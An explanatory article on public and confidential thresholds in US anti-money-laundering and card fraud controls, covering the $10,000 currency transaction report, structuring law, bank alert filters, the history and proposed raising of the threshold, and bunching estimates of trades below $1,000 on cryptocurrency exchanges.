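# Published and secret thresholds in anti-money-laundering and payment fraud controls

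## What is a threshold in financial crime control, and who may know it?

A threshold in financial crime control is an amount, count or score at which a control makes the bank file a report, ask for identification, send the transaction to staff for review, or refuse it. Banks and card issuers use thresholds against two kinds of crime. Money laundering is the handling of criminal proceeds so that they look legitimate, and the suspect is usually the bank's own customer. Payment fraud is the taking of money from somebody else's account or card, and the customer is the victim. A defrauded cardholder complains, but Jensen and Iosifidis (2023) point out in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* that laundering has no direct victim and can therefore go undetected for longer.

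Some thresholds are public, such as the $10,000 above which US banks must report cash transactions. The same banks run monitoring software with limits that they do not tell their customers. The examples here come from the United States, but the general duties are international. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards in this field, expects banks to know who their clients are and to monitor and report suspicious behaviour.

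### A cash deposit

Suppose that a café owner deposits $12,000 in banknotes at her bank. The first threshold she meets is public. A bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) on any cash deposit, withdrawal or exchange of more than $10,000, according to the FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a chapter of the manual that US bank examiners use. (The FFIEC is the council in which the federal bank regulators agree on common standards.) The rule covers only physical currency, not cheques or wire transfers, according to Wolters Kluwer's *General rule and definitions*. The bank must file the report even if nothing about the deposit looks suspicious. Some commercial customers qualify for an exemption, but assume that the café does not.

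The teller asks for identification. The bank must check a document such as a driving licence and enter its number on the report. Even a teller who has served the owner for years may not write "known customer" instead. The bank then has 15 calendar days to send the CTR to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects these reports.

The obvious way to avoid the rule is to deposit less money at a time. An aggregation rule prevents the simplest versions of this by adding several transactions together before comparing them with the threshold. If the owner deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $6,000 at another in the afternoon, and the bank knows that both deposits are hers, it must treat them as one deposit of $12,000. Weekend deposits count as the next business day's, so $6,000 on Saturday and $6,000 on Monday also trigger a report. Two companies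 with the same owner normally count as separate persons, but the bank may add their cash together if it finds that they do not operate separately, for instance because they share staff and an address, or because one repeatedly pays the other's expenses.

The bank does not aggregate deposits of $6,000 on Tuesday and $6,000 on Thursday, so it files no CTR. But if the owner split the money to avoid the report, she has committed structuring. The offence covers cash transactions "in any amount, at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days", provided that the person means to evade the reporting rule. A café that banks its takings twice a week without that intent does nothing wrong. Wolters Kluwer's *"Structuring" and your obligations with respect to structuring* reprints the examples the Treasury gave when it issued the definition in 1989. In one, a customer deposits $9,000 at 1:59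 p.m. and another $9,000 at 2:01 p.m., at a bank whose business day changes at 2 p.m. In another, a customer who hears that the bank will file a report asks for some of the cash back.

A bank that suspects structuring must file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the authorities. The FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* lists the public thresholds for this duty, which are $5,000 for a transaction that the bank suspects involves money laundering or evades the reporting rules, and $25,000 for a crime with no identifiable suspect. There is no minimum for crimes by the bank's own insiders. The manual calls the decision to file above these amounts "inherently subjective", whereas the decision to file a CTR depends only on arithmetic.

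To find the deposits that deserve such judgement, the bank sets its own confidential limits, called alert thresholds, above which its monitoring system flags a transaction for review. The manual leaves the figures to each bank but gives examples. One filter picks out cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and another picks out smaller ones, such as $3,000, that add up to $30,000 within 15 days. Both filters cover transactions below the public threshold so that the bank can catch people who stay slightly under it. The manual describes a bank that may miss these people because its filter reacts only to daily cash above $10,000. In one of the Treasury's examples, a customer deposits $8,000 on each of four days and on the fifth orders the bank to wire all $32,000 abroad. No single day's deposit triggers a CTR, but a filter that starts at $7,000 flags all four.

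In more elaborate systems, the threshold is a cut-off on a score. In the notation of Jensen and Iosifidis, the system estimates the probability *F(x)* that the bank should report transaction *x*, and raises an alarm whenever *F(x)* ≥ *ε*, where *ε* is the alert threshold. A lower *ε* flags more launderers but also more honest customers. A bank officer reviews each alarm and either dismisses it or reports the transaction to the authorities.

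Many alarms have innocent causes, such as an inheritance or the sale of a house. The 30-day deadline for filing a SAR therefore starts when the bank, after a review, finds the transaction suspicious, not when a control flags it. A false positive is an honest transaction or customer that a control flags. Jensen and Iosifidis cite an estimate that over 98% of money-laundering alarms can be false positives, which would leave fewer than 20 in every 1,000 worth reporting. The figure deserves some caution because it describes what the share can be, not the average across banks, and because banks generally receive little feedback on the reports they file, so they seldom find out which of their judgements were right.

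### A card payment

On her way home, the café owner tries to buy a $900 coffee grinder with her debit card. This time the control has to act before the money moves. The shop's terminal sends a request to the bank that issued the card, and the bank's system approves or declines it within seconds after checking her balance, the card's limits and usually a fraud score. One of these limits is a velocity limit, which caps the number or total value of transactions within a moving period such as 24 hours. Suppose the cap is $3,000 and she has spent $2,500 in the past 24 hours. The grinder would bring her total to $3,400, so the bank declines the payment. The terminal shows her that the payment was declined, but not which check caused it.

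She may have had some warning. Regulation E, the US consumer rule on electronic transfers, covers debit-card purchases because the money leaves the consumer's own account. According to its official commentary, which the Federal Reserve reproduces, a bank must generally disclose the details of its limits on the frequency and amount of transfers, even where the limits serve security. The bank may withhold details whose secrecy is essential to the security of the account or the system, but it must still say that limits exist. If it later raises a secret limit, it need not announce the change while secrecy remains essential. A bank that had no limits and introduces some must at least tell customers that it has done so.

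### What a threshold sets off

The deposit and the purchase between them met four different effects, and the customer does not notice all of them.

| Effect | Example | What the customer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic report | A CTR on $12,000 in cash | Nothing of the filing itself, though the bank may mention it |
| Identity check | The teller records a driving licence number | The request, at the counter |
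| Internal alert | The system flags four deposits of $8,000 | Nothing, unless staff come back with questions |
| Refusal | The bank declines a purchase above a velocity limit | The refusal, at once, though often not the reason |

The same threshold can have two of these effects. Cash above $10,000 triggers both the report and the identity check, so a customer who knows the rule can infer the report from the teller's request for identification. After an alert, an employee may call days later to ask where the money came from, but the customer cannot easily tell that call from a routine enquiry.

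Refusal is the only one of the four that stops the transaction. The $12,000 reaches the café's account whether or not the bank files a report or raises an alert. A person who is probing, or trying out transactions to locate a hidden threshold, also learns immediately from a refusal but learns nothing from a silent alert.

### Degrees of disclosure

Thresholds range from public to secret, with degrees in between. At the public end, the number itself is available to both businesses and their customers, as with the $10,000 line. FinCEN has also published a much lower figure for part of the south-western border. The National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* describes a September 2026 order that requires currency exchangers, cheque cashers and similar businesses in certain ZIP codes of Texas and New Mexico to file CTRs on cash transactions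 of $1,000 or more.

In the next category, the public knows the kind of rule but not the number. This includes the debit-card limits that a bank may partly withhold under Regulation E. The café owner can read in her account terms that limits apply without learning what they are. A bank may also withhold details about when a limit applies. In the Regulation E commentary's example, a bank caps cash withdrawals at $100 a day, but the cap may not be in force while its cash machines are offline. The bank may disclose that a daily limit applies without mentioning this exception.

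In other cases the customer learns of a limit only by hitting it. Suppose a bank's software scores each deposited cheque for signs of alteration and rejects those above a certain score. According to Mondaq's *Suspicious Activity Reports*, US regulators confirmed in a joint statement of September 2026 that the bank may then tell the customer it rejected the deposit because of suspected fraud. The customer now knows that a check exists and that this cheque failed it, but not where the cut-off is.

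Alert thresholds are usually kept more secret, and the supervisor may be the only one outside the bank who knows them. The FFIEC manual tells banks to restrict access to their monitoring systems, and says management should document its thresholds and be able to explain why they suit the bank's risks. Examiners review the monitoring systems and their reports under the procedures in the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* (the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the statute behind both CTRs and SARs). Examiners can therefore challenge thresholds that are kept secret from customers.

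Even the existence of a rule can be secret. The U.S. Code (2020) lets the Treasury order particular businesses to report transactions above an amount it chooses, and forbids those businesses to disclose "the existence of, or terms of, the order" except as the Treasury allows. The Treasury can also issue targeted orders publicly, as it did with the border order. Because the statute is public, the public can know that secret orders are possible, but not whether one applies to a particular business.

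A single bank uses thresholds with several of these degrees of secrecy. The café owner's bank applies the public $10,000 threshold and a confidential band somewhere below it to her cash, and perhaps a half-disclosed limit to her debit card. The manual that suggests a band of $7,000 to $10,000 is public, so she can know that banks commonly look at deposits in that range, but not what range her own bank has chosen or whether it looks at single deposits, totals over 15 days, or both.

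The public and the confidential threshold also depend on each other. A filter for deposits just under $10,000 is useful because people know that $10,000 is the figure to avoid. In principle, being caught by that filter has fairly mild consequences for an honest customer. Mondaq's *FinCEN Publishes FAQs To Reduce Certain Compliance Burdens Associated With SAR Filings* summarises October 2025 guidance in which FinCEN and the bank regulators said that transactions at or near $10,000 are not by themselves enough to require a SAR. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the CTR.

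### A secret rule and a secret suspicion

A secret threshold is a rule that a bank sets for every customer in a given group before any of them has acted, whereas a secret suspicion is a judgement about one person. Public discussion often groups both under bank secrecy, although they are kept secret for different reasons.

Banks have a legal duty to keep their suspicions secret. A US bank that files a suspicious activity report (SAR) may not tell anyone involved in the transaction, an act known as tipping off. According to the FFIEC manual, the bank must also keep it confidential when no SAR exists. If banks were free to say "no" whenever they had filed nothing, a refusal to answer would reveal that they had filed a report. The secrecy protects investigations, since a person who learns of a SAR may destroy evidence, move the money or flee, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Regulators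 Clarify* (2026). This danger presumably fades once there is nothing left to investigate.

The case for keeping a threshold secret is that anyone who knows it, including people the bank has never suspected, can plan around it. Jensen and Iosifidis note that launderers may change their behaviour in response to controls, and give the example of splitting cash into amounts below $10,000. Whether secrecy prevents this is an empirical question that stays open for as long as the threshold is in use. The objection to a secret threshold is that honest customers cannot avoid triggering it, whereas the objection to a secret suspicion is that the person suspected cannot answer it.

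One kind of secrecy can apply without the other. The $10,000 line is public, but a SAR about somebody who structured deposits to stay under it is confidential. An alert on a particular customer falls between the two cases, because a general rule produced it but it concerns one person. According to Jensen and Iosifidis, banks may not disclose information about alarms. But if a bank published an exact alert threshold, customers could work out which of their deposits had triggered alerts, though not whether the bank had filed a SAR.

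## Why is the $10,000 cash reporting line public?

The $10,000 threshold is set in a public federal regulation, so people who want to avoid a report can look up how much cash they can deposit without one. Publishing it therefore needs some justification. The Treasury left no record of why it chose the number. The reasons for making it public, which vary in strength, have to be inferred from how the rule works.

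### What the rule counts

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* sets the line at "more than $10,000", so the café owner's bank must report a cash deposit of $10,001 but not one of exactly $10,000.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation*, a bank adds up the day's cash in and cash out separately. If the owner deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day, neither total exceeds $10,000, so the bank files no CTR. The bank combines transactions across its own branches but not with those at other banks, so a deposit of $9,000 at each of two banks triggers no report from either.

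The rule covers transactions "by or on behalf of" the same person, so the bank may have to track both the person who hands over the cash and the person who owns it. If two employees each deposit $6,000 of a café's takings, the café's total is $12,000. A courier who deposits $6,000 for each of two unrelated shops also reaches $12,000. The bank must report both cases if it knows the facts.

### Where the number came from

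Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were making increasing use of banks. The Act told the Treasury to require reports that would be highly useful to investigators but did not name an amount. The Treasury chose $10,000 in a 1972 regulation. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, later asked why, FinCEN officials could find no record of the reasoning and did not know whether anyone had done a formal analysis, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). They thought the figure might go back to 1945, when the Treasury used wartime powers to demand monthly reports of currency transactions above $10,000, except those the institution judged legitimate. The 1945 notice did not explain the figure either.

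The Treasury has never adjusted the threshold for inflation. GAO calculates that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023, so the rule came to cover much more ordinary transactions as prices rose. Annual filings rose about 62%, from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. Inflation probably accounts for part of this, though banks also told GAO that automated systems now find more transactions to add together. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports in every year since 2014.

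### Reasons for publishing it

The reporting line is public partly because so many people have to apply it. Staff at banks, casinos, cheque cashers and other businesses that file CTRs need a figure they can use without exercising judgement. A figure known to every teller and casino cashier in the country would be very hard to keep from customers. Even if the Treasury had circulated it in confidence, regular customers would notice that tellers asked for extra details at $10,500 and not at $9,500.

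That is a good argument against trying to hide the number, but even with it public, banks disagree about what the aggregation rule requires before a customer reaches $10,000. Some banks told GAO that they record who is making every cash transaction. One large bank starts at $500, because it might later have to add that transaction to others, while three large banks collect this information only above $10,000. So a customer who knows the reporting threshold still does not know at what amount her bank will start asking who she is.

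Another argument for publishing the threshold is legal, since people cannot be expected to obey a rule they cannot read. Strictly speaking, this requires only that banks know the figure, because the duty to file a CTR falls on them. The statute allowed the Treasury to impose the duty on customers as well, but it chose not to. Congress has also accepted secrecy for the Treasury's confidential orders to particular businesses, which is feasible when only a handful have to know. But the CTR rule is a permanent duty on every bank and casino, and publication is the only realistic way to notify them all, so customers find out too.

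A more substantial reason is that filing a CTR records a transaction without accusing anyone. The form used to have a box that the bank could tick if it found the transaction suspicious. In 1992 Congress authorised a separate report for suspicions, and the box disappeared when SARs came into use. This left a large collection of names, addresses and account numbers that investigators could search.

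Law enforcement agencies mostly use currency transaction reports (CTRs) as records to search during investigations. GAO surveyed all 327 agencies with direct access to the reports, and 60% responded. It estimated that 96% of the agencies had used CTRs in the previous three years, and that 47% searched them as standard practice in every investigation or prosecution. Tax investigators told GAO that a CTR may identify who brought in a business's cash when the bank's other records do not. This use does not depend on surprise, because the café owner's $12,000 deposit goes into the database whether or not she knew about the threshold.

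Publishing the threshold helps people avoid being reported, including some of those investigators most want to find. Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed said that criminals know about CTRs and change their behaviour to avoid them, which is consistent with the bunching economists have measured below other published limits. Many of these officials saw an advantage in this, because avoiding a CTR can draw attention in other ways. The Drug Enforcement Administration said that drug sellers who try to stay under $10,000 may create patterns that lead to a SAR, or to a CTR on their combined transactions. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023.

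If the officials are right, the public threshold helps to catch some people because they avoid it. The figures support this only weakly, because they are counts of suspicions that banks reported, some of them about innocent customers, and nobody knows how many people stayed under the threshold unnoticed.

Investigators also leave most CTRs unopened. Of the 167 million filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, they had opened or downloaded about 5.4% through FinCEN's search portal by the end of the period. In a second count, which covered only 2023 but included agencies' own computer systems, GAO found that investigators had accessed fewer than 3% of the same reports. Access is an imperfect measure of use. The portal doesn't record an access when an investigator reads details from a CTR on the summary screen, while the tax investigators' system records one whenever a page loads, even if nobody looks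 at the report.

A low rate does not by itself make the record useless, just as a land registry can be worth keeping even if most entries go unread in a given year. I think the record's usefulness depends more on how far other records could replace it.

GAO estimated that 90% of the agencies could have used SARs if CTRs had been unavailable, and that 64% could have done so with similar efficiency. Yet 91% called CTRs important to their investigations or prosecutions.

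### Knowing the line and knowing the ban

Congress banned structuring in 1986 to deal with a problem that the public threshold had helped to create. The threshold had been public for 14 years by then, so the ban cannot explain why it was originally made public. The ban is still another reason for publishing it, since people cannot deliberately evade a report unless they know that some amount triggers it. Before the ban, several federal appeals courts had not treated structuring as a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, a chapter of an archived manual for prosecutors. The aggregation rule followed in 1987.

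The ban raised the question of what a person has to know to be guilty. That question reached the courts in the case of Waldemar Ratzlaf, who lost $160,000 at blackjack in Reno in 1988 and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994), a casino official told him that the casino had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but could take a cashier's cheque without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. When he learned that banks had to report too, he bought cheques, each for less than $10,000 and each from a different bank.

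Ratzlaf admitted he knew about the reports and meant to avoid them. He argued he could not be guilty of "willfully" breaking the law unless he also knew structuring was illegal, and the Court agreed by five votes to four. The majority gave the example of a small business owner who brings $9,500 in cash to the bank twice a week because she fears a report would make a tax audit more likely. The majority did not think her conduct was so obviously wrong that the government could convict her without proving she knew it was illegal.

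Since Congress removed the willfulness requirement from structuring prosecutions in September 1994, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report. A defendant must still know that large cash transactions lead to reports, but need not know that avoiding them is a crime. Customers are much more likely to hear about the $10,000 figure than about the ban on structuring. The Treasury proposed requiring banks to tell customers about the ban in 1988, but withdrew the proposal the following year.

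If the threshold were secret, almost nobody could form the intent that the offence requires. Homeland Security Investigations told GAO that even raising the threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about it, presumably because the new figure would take time to become as well known as $10,000.

### How the Treasury moves the line

The national threshold has not changed since 1972, but the Treasury can set a different one for part of the country. *Reports of certain domestic coin and currency transactions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows the Treasury to order extra reports from financial institutions in a geographic area if it has reasonable grounds to think the reports are necessary to carry out the reporting law and prevent evasion.

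In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money services businesses near the south-western border, such as cheque cashers, to report cash transactions above $200. It raised the figure to $1,000 in September 2025 and has since renewed the orders until March 2027. After more than half a century with one threshold, these businesses had to adopt two new ones within about six months.

Some evidence supports concentrating on these businesses. GAO found that in fiscal year 2023, law enforcement agencies accessed nearly 10% of the CTRs that money services businesses had filed from 2019 to 2023, compared with less than 3% of those from banks and credit unions. But nearly all of those reports were on transactions above $10,000, so we can't tell from them whether reports on $1,000 transactions are worth having.

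The orders also invite businesses to file SARs on customers who appear to be staying under the new threshold. This copies the national system, which has one report for people above the threshold and another for those who deliberately avoid it. However, the border threshold is much less well known than the $10,000 one. Someone who cashes a cheque for $1,200 may exceed it without having heard of it, but would not trigger a report for that amount at a bank on the same street, where the threshold is still $10,000. The order is public, but a customer would have to know the ZIP code, the type of business and the current order to work out which threshold applied.

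### Plans to raise the line

Banks would generally like a higher national threshold. FinCEN's estimates imply that a CTR costs about $3.40 to file, but several banks and credit unions put the cost at between $10 and $81, because staff have to collect missing details and check the forms. The STREAMLINE Act, a bill before Congress, would raise the threshold from $10,000 to $30,000, which is still less than half of what it would be if it had kept pace with inflation.

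GAO's data give an idea of what such a change would remove. The table covers CTRs filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023 and those that law enforcement opened or downloaded through FinCEN's portal in the same period.

| Value of transaction | Reports filed | Reports accessed | Share accessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $10,000, up to $20,000 | 107.0 million | 5.3 million | 5.0% |
| Over $20,000, up to $30,000 | 25.4 million | 1.4 million | 5.4% |
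| Over $30,000, up to $50,000 | 16.7 million | 1.0 million | 5.9% |
| Over $50,000, up to $72,880 | 6.5 million | 0.4 million | 6.3% |
| Over $72,880 | 12.0 million | 1.0 million | 8.5% |

A $30,000 threshold would have eliminated about 79% of the reports, but also about 74% of those that investigators accessed. These figures support arguments both for and against raising the threshold. Investigators access only a low percentage of the small reports, so banks do a lot of work for each one that proves useful. But small reports are so numerous that they still make up most of those accessed. An estimated 76% of agencies thought a higher threshold would harm their ability to fight crime, and the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators objected to GAO's suggestion that the Treasury could raise the threshold without making CTRs less valuable.

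When GAO asked 13 banks and credit unions which alternative would reduce their burden most, seven chose replacing CTRs with SARs, and six chose sending data on all cash transactions directly to FinCEN. Either change would leave customers with no $10,000 figure to stay under. Replacing CTRs with SARs would make reporting depend on the bank's confidential judgement, while sending all the data would give the government a record of every cash deposit. That would presumably alarm the privacy groups that told GAO they object to the collection of data on lawful transactions.

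Congress had required the Treasury to review the thresholds by January 2022, but the Treasury had still not delivered its report when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent appeared before a House committee on 15 September 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, Bessent said the Treasury might combine higher thresholds with "giving credit to institutions for the duration that they have known their clients". He gave no figures or timetable.

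No proposal to change the CTR threshold appears to have followed by the end of November 2026. Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) lists changes to CTRs among the reforms that FinCEN's April proposal on compliance programmes left out. FinCEN's 17 November proposal covers only how banks identify the owners of corporate customers, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). FinCEN also dropped an older plan to lower a different public threshold, to $250 for some cross-border transfers. Financial institutions will continue to keep and pass on information about cross-border transfers of $3,000 or more, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

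How much a customer could know about her threshold under Bessent's plan would depend on its design. If the Treasury published a scale, such as $10,000 for new customers and $20,000 after five years, the café owner could work out her own threshold, provided she knew whether the five years ran from the opening of her first personal account or the café's, and whether a bank merger would restart the count. If each bank instead decided which long-standing customers deserved the higher threshold, she couldn't tell from the regulation which one applied to her.

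Individual limits have a partial precedent. An old ruling on FinCEN's website describes a version of the rule under which banks reported cash above $10,000 or, for an exempt account, above that account's own "exemption limit". A rule based on tenure could go further by giving ordinary customers of the same bank different thresholds.

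## Do people keep their transactions below a published line?

People do keep their transactions below a published line on some cryptocurrency exchanges. Trades cluster just below the $1,000 or €1,000 threshold at which some countries require exchanges to check a customer's identity, but not where that threshold doesn't apply. There appears to be no similar public measurement for the $10,000 cash threshold in the United States, Canada or Australia. The evidence on cash comes from banks' suspicions and cases that prosecutors can prove.

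### How to measure an excess

Many people trade or deposit amounts below any given line for ordinary reasons, so a raw count of those transactions is weak evidence of avoidance. Researchers have to estimate how many there would have been without the line, using the amounts further away from it. Economists developed this technique, called bunching estimation, largely to study how people respond to taxes. Introductory courses rarely cover it, according to the World Bank's Development Impact blog, but the basic version needs little more than a histogram and a fitted curve.

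Suppose an exchange checks the identity of anyone who trades $1,000 or more. A researcher sorts all trades from $500 to $1,499 into bins $100 wide. She leaves out the two bins just below $1,000, because people who want to avoid the check would put their trades there. She fits a straight line to the counts in the other eight bins and uses it to estimate how many trades to expect in all ten.

| Size of trade | Observed | Expected | Difference |
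|---|---|---|---|
| $500–599 | 203 | 200 | +3 |
| $600–699 | 186 | 190 | −4 |
| $700–799 | 181 | 180 | +1 |
| $800–899 (left out of the fit) | 190 | 170 | +20 |
| $900–999 (left out of the fit) | 305 | 160 | +145 |
| $1,000–1,099 | 148 | 150 | −2 |
| $1,100–1,199 | 141 | 140 | +1 |
| $1,200–1,299 | 132 | 130 | +2 |
| $1,300–1,399 | 119 | 120 | −1 |
| $1,400–1,499 | 110 | 110 | 0 |

The two bins below the line should contain 330 trades but contain 495, so the excess is 165.

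Real counts usually follow a curve, so researchers fit a polynomial instead of a straight line. For a third-degree polynomial, the expected count in a bin is *β*₀ + *β*₁*Z* + *β*₂*Z*² + *β*₃*Z*³, where *Z* is the bin's distance from the published line. They choose the four *β* values that bring the curve closest to the counts outside the gap.

To compare a large exchange with a small one, the researcher has to express the excess relative to the expected number of trades. Dividing 165 by 330 gives 0.5, or 50% more trades than expected. The standard bunching estimate, *b*, uses a different divisor, the average expected count in a single bin:

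*b* = *B* / (*E* / *n*)

Here *B* is the excess, *E* is the expected number of trades in all the left-out bins, and *n* is the number of those bins. In the example, *b* = 165 / (330 / 2) = 1.0. This means the excess equals the average number of trades expected in one left-out bin, but it is easy to misread as "100% more trades than expected". Dividing *b* by *n* gives the correct proportion, 0.5.

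Some of the excess could be chance. The eight fitted counts miss the line by between −4 and +3, and bootstrapping uses these misses to estimate how much *b* could vary by chance. A computer adds a randomly drawn miss to each bin to create a new set of counts, then calculates *b* again. After 1,000 rounds, the standard deviation of the results serves as the standard error. In the example it is only about 0.02, because the invented counts have unusually little scatter. As a rule of thumb, an estimate more than two standard errors from zero is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

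The calculation relies on the fitted curve being right in the range where the researcher ignored the data. It also assumes that people who avoid the line end up close to it. Marx (2024), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, shows how the second assumption can fail when one period affects the next. A worker who turns down a raise to stay under an income limit starts from a lower salary the following year, so the limit also distorts incomes well below it.

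A related problem is that split payments make the researcher underestimate avoidance. Somebody who splits $3,000 into four trades of $750 adds four trades to a bin that the researcher uses to fit the line, which raises the number of trades she expects below the threshold.

### The $1,000 line on cryptocurrency exchanges

Banks rarely let outsiders see their customers' transactions, but cryptocurrency exchanges, where people trade currencies such as Bitcoin for dollars or euros, publish the size and time of each trade. Nershi (2025) used these data in *How strong are international standards in practice?* to test whether customers stay below a public threshold.

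The threshold came from the Financial Action Task Force, which in 2019 told its members to make exchanges screen customers who trade 1,000 dollars or euros or more. Screening includes verifying a customer's identity from reliable documents. Members had a year to comply. Some, such as Japan and Estonia, required screening only at or above the threshold. The United States and Australia required exchanges to screen every customer, while Turkey and some others had no rules in force by July 2020. Only customers in countries like Japan and Estonia had a reason to stay under 1,000.

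From 1 July to 3 September 2020, Nershi's servers queried the exchanges' public data feeds every 15 to 150 seconds. They recorded about 150 million trades of Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two most traded cryptocurrencies, for ordinary money. She collected the data herself because exchanges often inflate their trading volume by reporting fake trades to the websites that compile it. Her final sample has 45 trading pairs, such as Bitcoin to dollars, from 22 exchanges.

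She used bins 10 dollars or euros wide, left out the 100 units below the line, and fitted a third-degree polynomial to the rest of the range from 750 to 1,250. She then repeated the calculation at two placebo thresholds, 500 and 1,500, where no rule applies. An excess below these would suggest that people simply like amounts slightly under a round number. For Japanese exchanges, the real line was 100,000 yen and the placebos were 50,000 and 150,000 yen.

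| Exchanges | Below 500 (placebo) | Below 1,000 | Below 1,500 (placebo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening from 1,000 upwards | No excess, except Ethereum to yen | Excess in every combination except Ethereum to yen | No excess, except Ethereum to yen |
| Screening of all customers | Excess for Bitcoin | No excess; a shortfall for Ethereum | No excess |
| No screening rules | Excess in trades to dollars | No excess | No excess |

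In the table, "excess" means a statistically significant excess. The middle column fits the theory well, because customers bunch below 1,000 where crossing the line leads to a check, but not where everybody or nobody faces one. Nershi attributes the shortfall on exchanges that screen everyone to rounding, since people who might have traded $960 traded exactly $1,000 instead.

Exchanges without a screening threshold had an excess of trades below $500 that no rule can explain. Nershi attributes it to the larger number of small trades on those exchanges. That is plausible, but it means a placebo threshold can show bunching for reasons unrelated to regulation. Comparing groups of exchanges is therefore more persuasive than comparing 1,000 with the placebos on the same exchange.

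Ethereum-to-yen trades contradict the theory, with an excess below both placebos and none below the real line. *How Strong Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations in Practice?* (Nershi, 2020), an early draft of the study, reported almost the reverse. It covered about a month of trades and used placebos at 700 and 1,300. Its estimate for Ethereum to yen below the real line was among the largest, at 17.87 with a standard error of 2.49. The estimate for Bitcoin to yen fell from about 18 in the draft to about 8 in the published paper. The two versions use different periods and samples, and the Japanese results evidently depend heavily on these choices. The dollar and euro results are steadier, since both versions find an excess for both cryptocurrencies.

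### How large the excess is

On Coinmetro, for example, an Estonian exchange that screened from €1,000 upwards, the estimate for Bitcoin-to-euro trades is 58.80 (standard error 8.36). On Binance US, which had to screen everyone, the estimate for Bitcoin-to-dollar trades is 0.04 (standard error 1.96).

Coinmetro's excess of trades in the 100 euros below the line is enormous, at about 5.9 times the number expected in that range, which makes the total nearly seven times the expected number. Nershi reads the figure of 58.80 as nearly 59 times more trades than predicted, but her formula, given above, divides the excess by the average expected count in a single bin. The 100 euros make up ten bins, so the excess relative to the whole range is 58.80 / 10, or about 5.9.

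The same correction applies to the results for whole groups of exchanges, which show that Coinmetro is far from typical. For most combinations of currencies, the significant estimates are between 2 and 3, which Nershi again reads as multiples of the expected number. Under the formula, they mean 20% to 30% more trades than expected in the 100 units below the line, and the estimate of about 8 for Bitcoin to yen means 80% more.

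The Binance US estimate of 0.04 is also too imprecise, on its own, to show whether its customers behaved differently from those of the exchanges that do have a threshold. Its standard error is 1.96, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −3.8 to 3.9, a range that includes the 2 to 3 found for many of those exchanges.

Nershi also estimates the total value of the excess trades, meaning those beyond what the curve predicted, over the roughly two months. The estimates range from $8.6 million to $246.8 million for Bitcoin and from $3.2 million to $35.4 million for Ethereum, depending on the currency of the threshold. At about $950 a trade, the largest estimate would represent some 260,000 trades. Nobody knows how much of the money was criminal.

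### A new line in the British Virgin Islands

Exchanges in Estonia and the United States differ in more than their screening rules, so a before-and-after comparison is useful. On 10 July 2020, ten days into the data collection, the British Virgin Islands told its exchanges to screen customers who traded $1,000 or more. Nershi compared two exchanges there with exchanges in places that still had no rules.

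For each day, she calculated what share of the trades within $250 of the line fell into each $10 bin. She then took the change in these shares in the British Virgin Islands and subtracted the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. If the share just below $1,000 had risen from 2% to 10% on the newly regulated exchanges and from 2% to 2.4% on the others, the estimated effect would be 7.6 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced all the exchanges equally, such as a jump in the price of Bitcoin.

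The effect on Bitcoin trades was 7.6 points in the last $10 below the line and averaged 1.8 points per bin across the five bins within $50 of it. The Ethereum figures were 3.4 and 1.1 points. These are substantial changes because each bin covers only 2% of the range. Nershi found no significant effect below $500 or $1,500.

Five bins at 1.8 points each make 9 points, so most of the Bitcoin increase within $50 was in the last $10. Nershi had expected in her draft that experienced users would choose something like $950, since $999 looks like avoidance. Many of the customers in the British Virgin Islands apparently didn't take this precaution, perhaps because their exchange had given them no reason to, or because they saw nothing wrong in what they were doing.

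These results also provide a rough check on the size of the bunching estimates. They agree much better with reading an estimate as a number of bins than as a multiple of the expected number of trades. Nershi's separate estimate for Ethereum on the two exchanges after the change was about 2.5. The before-and-after test implies that the share of trades in the nearest five bins rose by only 5.5 percentage points, which equals 2.75 bins of average size. If there had been an extra 2.5 times the expected number of trades in the $100 below the line, that range would have held nearly half of all trades between $750 and $1,250.

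The test has serious limits, several of which Nershi acknowledges. She could not see when the exchanges began screening, and nine days are too few to establish that the two groups had been moving in parallel beforehand. The British Virgin Islands sample included only two exchanges, so a peculiarity of either could influence the result. Bitcoin trades there also bunched significantly below $1,000 before the new guidance. Nershi suggests that customers may have anticipated the guidance, but the earlier bunching could equally have another cause. The Ethereum result is more convincing because those trades showed no significant bunching beforehand.

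### Round numbers

People like round numbers, and a round amount of cryptocurrency can happen to be worth slightly less than $1,000. Five coins at $198 each cost $990, which would look like an attempt to stay below the line if you saw only the dollar amount. Nershi argues that this is unlikely to explain her results, because prices changed by the minute and differed between exchanges, so no single round quantity stayed just below the line for two months.

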